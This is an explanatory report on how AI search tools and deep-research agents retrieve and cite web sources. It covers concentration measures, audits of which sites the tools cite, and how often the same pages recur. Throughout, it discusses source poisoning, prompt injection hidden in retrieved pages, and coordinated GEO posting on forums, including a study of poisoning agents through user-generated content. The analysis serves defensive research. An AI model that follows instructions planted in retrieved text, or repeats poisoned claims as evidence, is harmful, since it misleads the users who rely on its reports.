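# Why AI research agents rely on a few web sources, and what that means for manipulation

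## How AI research tools search, read and cite the web

An AI search tool is a chatbot or search engine that retrieves web pages and answers a question in its own words, with links to some of those pages. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode work this way. A deep-research agent splits a question into many searches, reads the results and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer such agents, and researchers have released open ones, including STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink.

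An agent may run dozens of searches without consulting dozens of independent sources. Most users see only the finished text and its list of links, and a long list looks like wide reading.

An AI research agent probably consults fewer distinct sources than its number of searches suggests. *ITER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,482 recorded runs of an open agent, Tongyi-DeepResearch, in which each search returned ten documents. On average, 7.6 of the ten were new to the run on the second search, 6.6 on the third and 3.9 from the eighth onward. Of the documents that the agent opened, 54.9% came back in a later search, often in first place. One reason is that the agent's successive queries were far closer in meaning than queries from unrelated runs. The runs appear to have used research retrievers rather than a live commercial search engine, so the rates on the open web may differ.

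*Argus* (2026) points out that parallel agents often duplicate evidence instead of filling gaps, so running several at once does not necessarily help. Two different pages are also not always independent sources. A review site and a forum post may both repeat the same press release, and none of the measures described below would detect that.

### One question through the pipeline

When someone asks which antivirus program to buy for an old laptop, the model either searches the web or answers from what it learned in training. Models differ widely in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. They also analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and these logs show most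 of the steps that come after a model decides to search.

If the model searches, it first rewrites the question as one or more short queries, perhaps one about antivirus programs that need little memory and another about what owners of old laptops recommend. Nearly 80% of the donated prompts had more than 20 words, while almost all the queries had fewer than 10 to 15. The models averaged between 1.8 queries per prompt (Claude) and 4.6 (Grok). ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek sent several queries at once, while Claude sent one at a time, which let it adapt each query to the previous results.

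For each query, a search engine returns a list of page titles, addresses and short extracts called snippets. DeepSeek's search returned an average of 5.5 results per query, and ChatGPT's returned 14.1. ChatGPT's search returned about 43 results per prompt, which is roughly the number of queries per prompt times the results per query. The total therefore seems to count a page again each time it appears in the results.

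The amount of a page that reaches the model varies widely. *OpenResearcher* (2026) gives its agent one tool that returns snippets, one that opens a full page, and one that finds a passage within it. An agent that cannot open a page has to work from the snippet. According to Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink normally get only a snippet of about 25 words from a Reddit thread, because Reddit blocks their simple page requests.

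Even when these systems retrieve full pages, they discard much of the text. Co-STORM joins the text of all results and keeps 1,000 words per turn of its internal dialogue, while STORM keeps 4,000. OmniThink cuts pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and, for each section of its report, passes on the three pieces closest in meaning to that section. So a comment at the bottom of a long antivirus thread may never reach the model, even though the log lists the thread as retrieved.

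In longer runs, early results also seem to steer later searches. If the first pages all mention one antivirus program, for example, the next query may well contain its name. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) studied 14.44 million requests that outside agents had sent to a research search service. On average, 54% of the new words in a follow-up query had already appeared in text that the service returned earlier in the session. The logs do not include the agents' prompts or memory, so the words may have come from elsewhere.

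Finally, the model writes its answer and adds links, usually to a small share of the search results. In the donated conversations, Grok cited 1.8% of the results, ChatGPT 13.3%, Claude 19.9% and DeepSeek 34.1%.

This differs from an older method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In its basic form, an operator indexes a fixed collection, such as a company's manuals. The software converts the user's question into a vector (a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning), finds the passages with the nearest vectors and passes them to the model. It does this once per question. An outsider needs write access to the collection to plant text in it.

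An AI search tool searches the open web instead of a collection of documents, using queries the model writes instead of the user's question. A deep-research agent also plans its work and searches repeatedly. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of retrieval rounds at tens to hundreds and divides the work into retrieval, planning, evidence integration and report generation. Outsiders who want to manipulate the report cannot know the queries in advance or force a particular page into the results, but they can publish on the open web, and every extra query gives a page another chance to appear.

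### Retrieved, cited, used, mentioned

Studies of these systems measure different things. Some count the pages a search returns, and others count the pages the answer links to. A few estimate how much a page influenced the answer's text, or check whether a specific claim from the page appears in it. A high result on one measure does not guarantee a high result on another.

Researchers can log every page an open system retrieves. For OpenAI's and Google's deep-research products, Zhang and colleagues could observe only the citations, so the number of cited pages is a lower bound on the number retrieved. Where both counts are available, *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of cited documents by the number of retrieved documents and calls the result document utilization.

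Uncited pages matter because the answer may still rest on them. When Amani and colleagues checked claims against the retrieved pages, between 14% and 53% of claims on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported only by results that the answer did not cite. Some of those claims may have come from the model's training and merely agree with the page. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) called the difference between pages visited and pages cited an "attribution gap". Their data come from models of spring 2025, so the gap sizes are out of date, but search logs can still be incomplete. The logs for GPT-4o matched its citations so closely that Strauss, Yang and colleagues suspected OpenAI of leaving out other pages the model had read.

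A cited page may also contribute very little to the answer. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) scores a page's influence by how often and how early the answer refers to it, how many paragraphs do so, and how much wording the page and the answer share. That is a reasonable proxy, though a page full of common knowledge would score well on shared wording even if the model could have written the same text without it.

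A cleaner test is to plant something that exists nowhere else. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, put invented phrases and figures into their own posts as markers. They recorded separately whether an answer cited a post and whether it repeated a marker, and some tools cited the posts without repeating any. Zhang and colleagues likewise separate exposure (the altered text reaches the agent), citation, and mention of the planted name. They saw no mentions without exposure, so in their experiments

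P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention, given exposure).

If a page reaches the agent in 60% of runs and the agent repeats the planted name in half of those runs, the name appears in 30% of reports. When a name appears in few reports, it can be because the page seldom came up or because the agent often left the name out, and a defence would have to address whichever applies.

Many audits count citations by site rather than by page, and a site like reddit.com has millions of pages. A large share for Reddit shows that forum text gets into answers, but not that any one thread matters. Someone who adds a comment changes one page, and if Reddit's citations are spread over thousands of threads, that comment will rarely reach anyone. Site-level findings also don't establish who wrote each cited page. Liu and colleagues checked whether new accounts could publish on heavily cited sites, and they note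 that ordinary users did not necessarily write every cited page on the sites where this was possible.

### Measuring concentration

A small example shows how the usual measures behave. Ten related questions produce twenty citations, two per answer, and these go to five sites in the proportions 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1. (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, use the same five counts to explain the Gini coefficient.)

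The top-k share is the fraction of citations that go to the k most cited sites. Here the top-1 share is 50% and the top-2 share is 70%. This measure is easy to read, but it depends on the choice of k and doesn't show how the remaining citations are spread.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. Arrange the n sites from least to most cited, call their counts y₁ to yₙ, and calculate

G = 2 × (1·y₁ + 2·y₂ + … + n·yₙ) / (n × total citations) − (n + 1)/n.

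For the five sites, this gives 160/100 − 6/5 = 0.4. Zero means all sites receive the same number of citations, and values near 1 mean one site receives almost all of them.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to measure market concentration, is the sum of the squared shares: 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.15² + 0.1² + 0.05² = 0.325. Its inverse, about 3.1, is the effective number of sources, meaning that citations to the five sites are as concentrated as if they were split equally among about three. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) uses a normalized HHI, which runs from 0 to 1, to describe where AI search tools send visitors.

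Now add to the list five sites that the tool could have cited and never did.

| Measure | Five cited sites | With five uncited sites added |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 share | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| HHI | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Effective number of sources (1/HHI) | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Normalized HHI, (HHI − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n) | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The Gini coefficient rises from moderate to high between the two columns, even though the tool behaves the same way in both. Audits can avoid the arbitrary choice of which uncited sites to count by including only sites that received at least one citation, as *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) does. Even so, results from two studies can be reliably compared only if both chose which sites to include in the same way.

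The Gini coefficient also doesn't measure the number of sources, since it is 0 for two equally cited sites and for two thousand. The HHI is 0.5 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second, but it mostly reflects the largest sites and is barely affected by the long tail. The choice of measure can change how tools rank. Of four tools in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Perplexity has the highest top-25 share, while ChatGPT has the highest Gini coefficient.

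Most studies compare two lists of sources using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items in both lists divided by the number in either. If a tool cites five pages on Monday and five on Tuesday, and two are the same, the overlap is 2/8 = 0.25 and the Jaccard distance (one minus the overlap) is 0.75. For two lists of equal length, an overlap of 0.35 means that about half of each list (52%) also appears in the other. The number is easy to misread, and Schulte and colleagues explain 0.35 as roughly 65% of sources changing from one day to the next.

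Unequal lengths also lower the score. If all five pages in one list appear in another list of twenty, the score is only 0.25. The measure ignores the order of the sources, and its result depends on whether researchers compare pages or domains. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) compares domains, so two different Reddit threads count as a match. Researchers must also decide how to treat answers that cite nothing. Schulte and colleagues give a pair of answers a zero if only one cites nothing and exclude the pair if both do.

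The same study found high Gini coefficients even though the source lists changed a great deal between runs. Concentration can be high when overlap is low because a few sites can dominate the overall total while each answer draws on a different handful.

To measure how often searches return the same page, which these figures don't show, Zhang and colleagues define a page's recurrence as the share of questions in the set for which a search returned it. Suppose the site with ten citations in the example appeared once per question, and the agent cited everything it retrieved from there. If all ten citations go to one thread, that thread has a recurrence of 1, and if they go to ten different threads, each has a recurrence of 0.1. Every number in the table is the same in both cases, but a manipulator needs one comment in the first case and ten in the second.

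Recurrence is an imperfect measure because it counts a page as retrieved even if the page ranked last and the system cut it before the model read any of it. Recurrence also depends on how similar the questions are, since ten rewordings of one question will return more of the same pages than ten different questions about antivirus software.

### Authority, poisoning and optimization

Writers on AI search often use "authoritative" to describe several properties of a source, including its popularity and its publisher's reliability. Amani and colleagues report that chatbots tend to cite more authoritative domains, based on the Tranco list, which ranks sites by popularity. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* measures publisher reliability, using ratings of news outlets that combine the judgments of fact-checkers and rating services. These ratings describe the outlet as a whole,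 not the individual article, and they covered 71.5% of the news domains in that study.

Of the three properties, control over who may write on a site matters most for manipulation. Liu and colleagues measured it by trying to open accounts and publish harmless test posts on 22 platforms. They recorded the account requirements, posting limits, review times and risk of deletion, which they collectively call the publication barrier. Reddit is among the most popular sites in the world, but no single publisher is responsible for its content, and a new user needs only an email address to join. Posting freely is harder, because Reddit requires karma (points earned through earlier activity) and its communities delete posts strictly. A preference for popular sites therefore doesn't guarantee anything about who wrote the text a model reads.

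Source poisoning means placing false or promotional text where an AI system will retrieve it as evidence, such as an invented test result in a forum thread about antivirus programs. Prompt injection instead hides instructions to the model in the text it reads, for instance to recommend a product regardless of what other pages say. Luo and colleagues warn that defences built around detecting instructions miss source poisoning, because a false but ordinary-looking product review contains no instructions.

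Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of writing or placing content so that AI answers cite or recommend it. Much of it is ordinary marketing, such as adding statistics and clear headings to a company's own pages. But GEO can also be source poisoning, as when an agency plants recommendations for a client across public forums. Liu and colleagues surveyed GEO providers and found firms that advertise coordinated posting on several platforms as a service.

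## What audits find about the sources AI search tools cite

Audits of deployed AI search tools consistently find that the tools cite thousands of different sites but give a large share of their links to a small group of them. The findings differ on whether citations are more concentrated than ordinary search engine results, and on whether the tools prefer well-known or obscure sites. Differences in method explain much of this disagreement, but not all of it.

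### A few sites lead, but they differ by tool and subject

Liu and colleagues compared ten tools, more than anyone else. In March 2026, they asked each tool 120 questions, once each, and collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 sites. Four of the tools (ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and Google's AI search) belong to the English-language web, and six (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao) are Chinese. About half of the questions were in Chinese. The 120 questions were divided equally among product recommendations, technical documentation, news, and matters of experience or opinion.

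DeepSeek spread its citations most widely, with 20.5% going to its 20 most cited sites. At Wenxin, the chatbot of the search company Baidu, 70.8% of citations went to the top 20 sites, and 20% went to Baidu's publishing platform Baijiahao alone. ChatGPT's most cited site was Wikipedia, with only 3.2%, and Perplexity's was YouTube, with 3.7%.

The concentration appears within each type of question, so it isn't a result of mixing them. The median tool's top 20 sites received 46.8% of its citations on product questions, 45.2% on opinion questions, 41.5% on technical questions and 30.7% on news. These shares are inflated because each group contains only 30 questions. Kimi, for example, cited about seven sources per question, or roughly 200 per group, so 20 sites cited once each would already make up about 10% of a group's citations, compared with 2.4% over all 120 questions.

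In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 7,675 sites. The Gini coefficient of citations across sites was 0.68 for the four tools together and ranged from 0.49 (Copilot) to 0.65 (ChatGPT) for single tools. The combined figure is high largely because the tools cited 59.1% of the sites exactly once, rather than because a handful of sites crowd out the rest. The 25 most cited sites received only 23.8% of the citations.

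The most cited sites vary heavily by subject. In that audit, government sites received a third of the citations that went to the top 25, or about 8% of all citations. Wikipedia received 3.6% of all citations, and the leading social media sites, including Reddit and YouTube, about 2%. When the product and opinion questions were included, Liu and colleagues found that Grok and Google's AI search both cited Reddit most. This difference matters for manipulation because an outsider can't add text to a government site. In the ten-tool audit, by contrast, an average of 8.2 of each tool's ten most cited sites let ordinary users publish something.

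Anyone can start a website, so the long tail is also open to outsiders. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing, and it flagged about 16% of them. Of the flagged pages, 97.1% were on sites outside the top 25. The true share of AI-written pages may well be higher, because when the researchers tested Pangram on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, it missed about 31%. AI-written pages aren't necessarily false or manipulative, but the figures suggest that the tools don't cite only established publishers.

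### Little overlap between tools

One tool may rarely cite a site that another cites constantly. Liu and colleagues compared the top 20 sites for every pair of the ten tools and found a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.201, which means that two tools typically shared six or seven of the 20. Some pairs overlapped much more. Google's AI search and Grok shared eight of their top ten sites, and DeepSeek and Qwen shared six. Overlap was lowest between English-language and Chinese tools. Unusually, all ten tools cited the shopping site SMZDM.

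The search results the models receive differ in the same way. In the donated conversations that Amani and colleagues analysed, reddit.com and youtube.com dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's. The Chinese social network Xiaohongshu was prominent only in DeepSeek's results.

Overlap almost disappears when researchers compare pages instead of sites. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) gave ChatGPT, Google, Perplexity and Copilot the same prompts and compared the exact URLs they cited. Even for the prompt with the most agreement, the average Jaccard overlap was below 0.03. Someone who gets a page cited by one tool therefore can't count on the others citing it. A site popular with several tools offers a better chance of reaching all of them, though perhaps through different pages.

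Ordinary search engines also show low overlap. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary results from Google and Bing for 100 queries using rank-biased overlap, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to agreement near the top of a list. Google and Bing scored 0.14. Google's ordinary results had more in common with its own AI products, scoring 0.23 with AI Overviews (the summaries above the search results) and 0.21 with Gemini in the main set of queries. So two AI tools that use different search engines would probably cite different sources even if their models selected sources in the same way.

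### Sites owned by the tool's parent company

Several Chinese tools rely heavily on sites owned by their parent companies. Liu and colleagues found that Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to sites owned by Baidu, Doubao gave 25.9% to sites owned by ByteDance, and Yuanbao gave 14.2% to sites owned by Tencent. These shares were 13.7, 13.5 and 6.3 times, respectively, what the same sites received on the other tools.

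The baseline includes English-language tools that rarely cite Chinese sites, which exaggerates these ratios. But language can't fully explain them, because none of the other five Chinese tools cited Baijiahao. Citation counts can't show whether Baidu favours its own platform or its search index contains more of that platform's pages than its competitors' indexes do.

Google allows a cleaner comparison because its ordinary search engine is a baseline for its AI products. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues sent 11,500 queries to Google Search and Gemini, and collected an AI Overview whenever Google produced one. AI Overviews linked to google.com and youtube.com on significantly more queries than ordinary results did. Gemini also cited YouTube more often than ordinary results did, but by a smaller margin.

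A user's choice of AI search tool partly determines whose platforms the evidence comes from. If the company that owns the tool also owns a video or article platform, that platform may be a better target for manipulators than its general popularity suggests.

### News citations

For Western tools, the only strong evidence of heavy concentration is in news citations. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang analysed 366,087 citations from real users' conversations with 12 models between March and May 2025. Only 9% of the citations went to news outlets. Of their news citations, OpenAI's models gave 67.3% to their top 20 outlets, including 22.8% to Reuters and 12.2% to the Associated Press. Google's models gave 31.9% to their own top 20, and Perplexity's gave 28.5% to theirs.

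Models from the same company cited very similar outlets. The cosine similarity of their citation counts, where 1 means identical proportions, ranged from 0.82 to 0.99, compared with 0.11 to 0.58 for models from different companies. This suggests the company's search system or publisher relationships matter more than the particular model, although an observational study can't establish the cause.

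In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated* (2026), Nielsen compared AI tools with older ways of reaching news. He used data from Roa Powell and Carsten Jung of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, who had put 100 made-up UK news queries to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. He calculated each tool's Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, from the shares of its ten leading news brands. He then compared the results with 2017 figures that he and Richard Fletcher had calculated for news that people in the UK reached directly or through search, aggregators and social media. The AI tools were far more concentrated than any of these routes, including direct visits to news sites, the most concentrated online route in 2017.

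Nielsen warns that the comparison is not like-for-like. The 2017 data mostly record which sites a panel of real people visited, while the 2026 data count the brands in answers to invented questions. A person's reading over several weeks covers local news, sport and hobbies that 100 test queries may leave out. The news market also changed in between. The gap may be real, but to show that, researchers would need to send the same queries to the AI tools and a search engine in the same month.

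Both studies show that AI answers about current events may draw on very few publishers, especially with OpenAI's 2025 models. They don't show that AI made news search narrower, because earlier audits of Google that Yang cites also found news results concentrated on a few popular outlets. Most of the publishers have professional editors, so an outsider would find this concentration harder to exploit than heavy reliance on a forum. But an error at Reuters could spread into many answers.

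### Are AI citations more concentrated than search results?

Figures for AI tools alone can't show whether their sources are more concentrated than ordinary search results, which are concentrated too. The largest direct comparison, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), suggests that they are less concentrated. This team, which is not the Zhang team that tested STORM and Co-STORM, ran 55,936 queries through ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Copilot and Google's AI Mode, and through Google and Bing. Most of the queries came from topics trending in the United States in July and August 2025, either as bare keywords or as related questions that Google suggested. Another 2,281 were controversial questions from Quora.

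The AI tools cited an average of 4.3 pages from 3.4 sites per answer, while the first results page of Google or Bing listed an average of 10.3 pages from 7.3 sites. But all six AI tools had lower Gini coefficients than either search engine, which means their citations were spread more evenly over the sites they used. Of the sites in the data, 37% appeared only in AI answers, 38% in both AI answers and ordinary search, and the rest only in ordinary search.

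Over nearly 56,000 queries, none of the six tools was more concentrated than Google. This is good evidence that AI search doesn't necessarily send everyone to fewer places. The evidence that the tools were less concentrated is weaker. Gemini and Grok differed significantly from both Google and Bing, ChatGPT differed significantly only from Google, and the other three showed no significant difference from either.

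Zhang, Ye and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the Gemini and Grok results. Gemini cited no website in 38% of its answers, and Grok cited none in 82%. A tool that gives few citations has fewer chances to cite the same site again, so its counts look more equal. A fair test would draw the same number of citations from each system before calculating the coefficient.

A tool can also spread its citations evenly over most sites while depending heavily on one. Gemini had a low Gini coefficient, but 41% of its citations to sites with a credibility rating went to Wikipedia. That percentage is more useful than the coefficient for judging whether a tool relies on a particular source.

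The 37% figure needs a similar correction. It compares the pooled sources of six AI tools with the first pages of only two search engines. Copilot alone contributed about 1.03 million of the 2.2 million cited sources listed for the six tools. Pooling more tools will turn up more sites that are missing from the search engines' first pages, even if no single tool cites especially many of them.

*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compares Google with five AI systems, using 4,706 queries on politics, science, shopping, recent events and general knowledge sent in September 2025. On average, 53% of the sites that AI Overviews cited were missing from Google's first ten results for the same query, but only 27% were missing from the first 100. The measured overlap therefore depends heavily on the cut-off, since about half of the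 sites missing from the first ten results appeared lower in the first 100.

That is still a real change for users, who rarely look past the first page. It brings lower-ranked sites into view and gives them a chance to influence an answer. But citing different sites doesn't always mean covering more concepts. Kirsten and colleagues used a language model to list the main concepts in each set of results and found that ordinary Google results covered 78% of them on average, while the AI systems covered between 71% and 78%. The first five Google results were usually enough for high coverage.

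The audits conflict less than their headline findings suggest. Liu and colleagues, like Allaham and Diakopoulos, found that a few sites receive a disproportionate share of AI citations. That can be true even if, as Zhang, Ye and colleagues found, a few sites receive a similar or larger share of ordinary search results. The audits still conflict over news, where Nielsen's index suggests that AI citations are more concentrated than search results, but the data differ too much to say who is right.

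### Are the cited sites popular or obscure?

The same three comparisons with ordinary search engines also measured site popularity, using the Tranco list. Zhang, Ye and colleagues conclude that AI tools other than ChatGPT tend to cite less popular sites than search engines do. Based on their median ranks, this is true in comparison with Google, but not always with Bing.

| System | Median popularity rank of sites (lower is more popular) |
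|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 713 |
| Google, ordinary results | 746 |
| Perplexity | 1,362 |
| Google AI Mode | 1,809 |
| Bing, ordinary results | 2,412 |
| Grok | 2,507 |
| Gemini | 3,805 |
| Copilot | 3,912 |

The median site that Perplexity, AI Mode or ChatGPT cites is more popular than the median site Bing returns. So whether AI search seems to favor more popular or less popular sites depends partly on which search engine researchers compare it with.

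The median rank also depends on the questions asked. Kirsten and colleagues found a median rank of 2,352 for Google's ordinary results, about three times the figure in the table, even though both teams collected data within a few months of each other. Trending topics often involve celebrities and sport, which large media sites cover, while questions on subjects such as discrete search or bedroom dressers lead to more specialised pages. The two teams may also have counted repeated sites differently. Comparing ranks from different audits is therefore not very informative.

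Comparisons within each audit are more informative. For the five AI systems Kirsten and colleagues tested, 81% to 86% of cited sites were among the million most visited, compared with 89% for Google. Perplexity's Sonar model had the least popular median site, at rank 5,647. GPT-4o, another OpenAI system, was the exception. When it was allowed to decide whether to search, its median site ranked 1,124, making it much more popular than Google's. GPT-4o also had the largest share of citations outside the top million, so it seems to have cited both very well-known sites and some obscure ones. It cited only about one page for every four queries, so its figures are less reliable than the others.

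Grossman and colleagues, using newer data and more queries, also found that Google's AI tools draw less on popular sites than its ordinary search does. Ordinary search took 37.8% of its results from the 1,000 most popular sites. The share was 1.3 percentage points lower for AI Overviews and 9.9 points lower for Gemini. The gap was much wider at the top of the list, where users are most likely to look. The first result came from one of those sites on 52.7% of queries for ordinary search, 40.0% for AI Overviews and 32.6% for Gemini.

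Both AI products were also significantly less likely than Google Search to cite government sites and educational institutions. This is consistent with *Synthetic Sources?*, which found that AI tools often cited government sites. That audit covered health, politics and the environment, where official sources are abundant, and didn't measure how often Google would have listed them for the same questions.

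Amani and colleagues compared the pages a chatbot cited with all the pages its own search had returned, and found that the cited pages came from more popular sites. This seems to contradict the findings above, but Zhang, Kirsten, Grossman and their colleagues instead compared cited pages with what Google would have shown.

Suppose a chatbot's search returns ten pages from sites with a median popularity rank of 8,000, and the chatbot cites three from sites with a median rank of 4,000. It has favored the more popular sites in its results, but the sites it cites are still less popular than those on a Google results page with a median rank of 746. The search can bring in less popular sites, and the choice of what to cite then partly offsets this. Zhang, Ye and colleagues report a related pattern. When an AI tool and a search engine used the same site, the search engine ranked that site first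 more often than in any other position.

This account fits the findings, but no single audit has tested both steps on the same questions. Amani and colleagues also used later models than the 2025 studies, so a change in the models could explain part of the difference. The cited pages in their data also include a small number that the model supplied from memory.

The difference between OpenAI's systems and the other tools looks real, because it appears in two audits that asked different questions, and Yang's news data also suggest it. For most other tools, the 2025 evidence suggests a modest shift away from the most popular sites. That gives small sites more chances to be cited, including those run by honest specialists and those set up to influence AI answers.

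### Why audits report different numbers for the same tool

The number of sources cited per answer varies greatly between audits. On average, ChatGPT cited 12.6 pages per question in Liu and colleagues' data, 14.7 in *Synthetic Sources?* and 17.8 in *Scoring With the Engine*. Copilot cited 8.4 in *Synthetic Sources?* and 4.5 in *Scoring With the Engine*. Perplexity cited almost exactly ten in two of the three audits, which looks like a product setting rather than a number adjusted to the evidence each question needs.

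The number of citations counted for Grok can depend heavily on what researchers call a citation. Zhang, Ye and colleagues found that it cited nothing in most answers in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, it gave sources for every question that Liu and colleagues asked, with an average of 52.2. The product may have changed, but the higher figure may also include everything Grok displayed as a source, whether or not a sentence linked to it. In the donated conversations, Amani and colleagues counted an average of only 0.7 cited pages per Grok answer, while its searches returned about 41 results per prompt, which is much closer to 52.2.

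This also affects the pooled data. Grok supplied 6,264 of the 17,211 citations in the ten-tool audit, or 36%. Many of Reddit's 572 citations across four tools, for example, probably came from Grok. The concentration figures for individual tools don't have this problem.

Audit results also depend on how researchers access a tool. Zhang, Ye and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash in a browser and found many answers without sources. Grossman and colleagues used the same model through Google's programming interface (API) with search switched on, and had to exclude only 121 Gemini answers for lack of sources. The remaining answers cited an average of 9.7 sources, compared with 8.8 for ordinary Google results. So the finding that AI answers cite fewer pages than a search engine lists does not hold for every tool or setting.

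Amani and colleagues found that ChatGPT's ten leading sites supplied 21.3% of search results in donated conversations, but 47.8% when they sent prompts through the API. The API test involved one recent model and only 140 prompts that led to a search, whereas the donated conversations covered many users, subjects and model versions. A narrower set of questions usually makes the leading sites look more dominant. For Grok, the two figures were close, at 32.3% in donated conversations and 29% through the API.

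Even the phone and web versions of one product can cite different sites. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 614 queries to both versions of Doubao, DeepSeek, Yuanbao and Qwen, three times each. Only about half of the cited sites overlapped between a tool's app and its website. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs, which also limits audits that ask each question once. The team works for a GEO company, which has an interest in visibility on these platforms, but its result suggests that audits using only a browser may not reflect what app users see.

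All three direct comparisons with ordinary search engines used data from the second half of 2025. Later audits cover newer products but don't compare them with ordinary search engines. A change like the one at Grok, whatever its cause, could easily alter the ranking of tools even if the web stayed the same.

### What is known about deep-research modes

Almost all of this evidence concerns short answers. Studies of deep-research modes mostly measure how many sources the modes cite and how well those sources support the text, and provide very little evidence about how the citations are distributed among sites.

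In August 2025, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five deep research modes with 303 questions, of which 168 were debate questions and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. On average, Copilot's Think Deeper mode listed 3.6 sources, Perplexity's deep research 7.7, GPT-5's 18.3, Gemini's 33.2 and You.com's 57.2. Readers can therefore infer little from the label "deep research" about how many sources a report will list.

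A longer list of sources wasn't necessarily better. You.com's reports left 66.3% of their listed sources uncited, while GPT-5's cited every one. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also calculated the smallest set of listed sources that would support every statement that at least one of them supported. That set contained 87.5% of GPT-5's sources but 33.1% of Gemini's, or about 11 of 33.

The measure doesn't distinguish whether the other 22 are useful confirmation or mere repetition. It can also be low because the listed sources support few of the tool's statements. Only 5.5% of Perplexity's sources were necessary in this sense, but 97.5% of its relevant statements had no support in any listed source. A language model judged whether each source supported each statement. Its judgements had a correlation of 0.62 with those of human annotators, so small differences between tools mean little.

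Deep-research modes seem to cite far more sources than the same company's standard model. *ReportBench* (2025) tested research agents on the kind of work that goes into an academic survey article and compared their references with those of published surveys. Gemini Deep Research averaged 32.4 references per report, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model underneath it, averaged 4.3. Deep Research found more of the surveys' references, but still very few (3.6%, compared with 1.0%), and a smaller share of the references it cited matched the surveys (14.5%, compared with 26.9%). Both systems may have found good papers that the surveys left out, so a reference that doesn't match isn't always an error.

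A much smaller test suggests that these modes differ in the kind of source they accept. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) describes repeatedly giving Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT the same request for research articles. Claude cited 33 to 44 papers per run and ChatGPT 15 to 25. The prompt allowed only research articles, but Gemini included five to ten blogs, tutorials and similar pages each time. Even the most consistent of the three changed about 70% of its references between runs.

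None of these three studies reports a Gini coefficient or top-20 share for a deep-research mode, or compares the sites it cites with Google's. We therefore can't tell from them whether a report with 30 references draws on 30 different publishers or repeatedly on a few large ones. Most of the questions were also academic or political, so the studies provide little evidence about what a deep-research agent reads when someone asks it to choose a laptop or a hotel, where forums and review sites are likely to matter more.

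## Whether the same sources return when a question is reworded, repeated or asked later

If an agent reads the same forum thread no matter how people word a question, one misleading comment in that thread can affect many reports. Zhang and colleagues found that the same pages keep returning on everyday subjects such as dating apps and cancelling an internet contract. Other researchers found that AI search tools replace most of their cited sites after a slight rewording, and often replace many of them even when the wording stays the same. These findings can both be true, because one page can keep returning while the rest of the list changes.

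### Pages that return for differently worded questions

Zhang and colleagues began with 230 questions on 199 topics and had GPT-5.1 write ten rewordings of each, varying the grammar, formality, urgency and location. They then randomly chose 11 topics, which contained 176 of the resulting 4,334 questions. Most of these topics consist of one question and its ten rewordings, but some combine two or three related questions. For example, the topic on cancelling Comcast's Xfinity internet service includes requests for the company's phone number.

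The researchers ran every question through STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink without altering any page. All three systems used Google results from the same search service. The researchers counted pages on eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia, as user-generated. These made up 16.7% of the pages Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% for STORM and 23.4% for OmniThink, and Reddit supplied more than half of them for each system. The number of user-generated pages per question varied more, with about five for STORM, two for Co-STORM and between one and two for OmniThink.

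Zhang and colleagues counted a page as recurring if an agent retrieved it for at least two questions in the same topic. The table shows how many user-generated pages recurred.

| Topic | Questions | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling Comcast Xfinity | 33 | 20 | 48 | 8 |
| Cancelling Amazon Prime | 22 | 10 | 36 | 3 |
| Dating apps | 11 | 7 | 24 | 5 |
| Comparison of two vacuum cleaners | 11 | 5 | 19 | 7 |
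| Mexican food near Austin | 11 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Brunch in Detroit | 11 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Alternatives to AAA roadside assistance | 11 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Antivirus software | 11 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Cryptocurrency investments | 22 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
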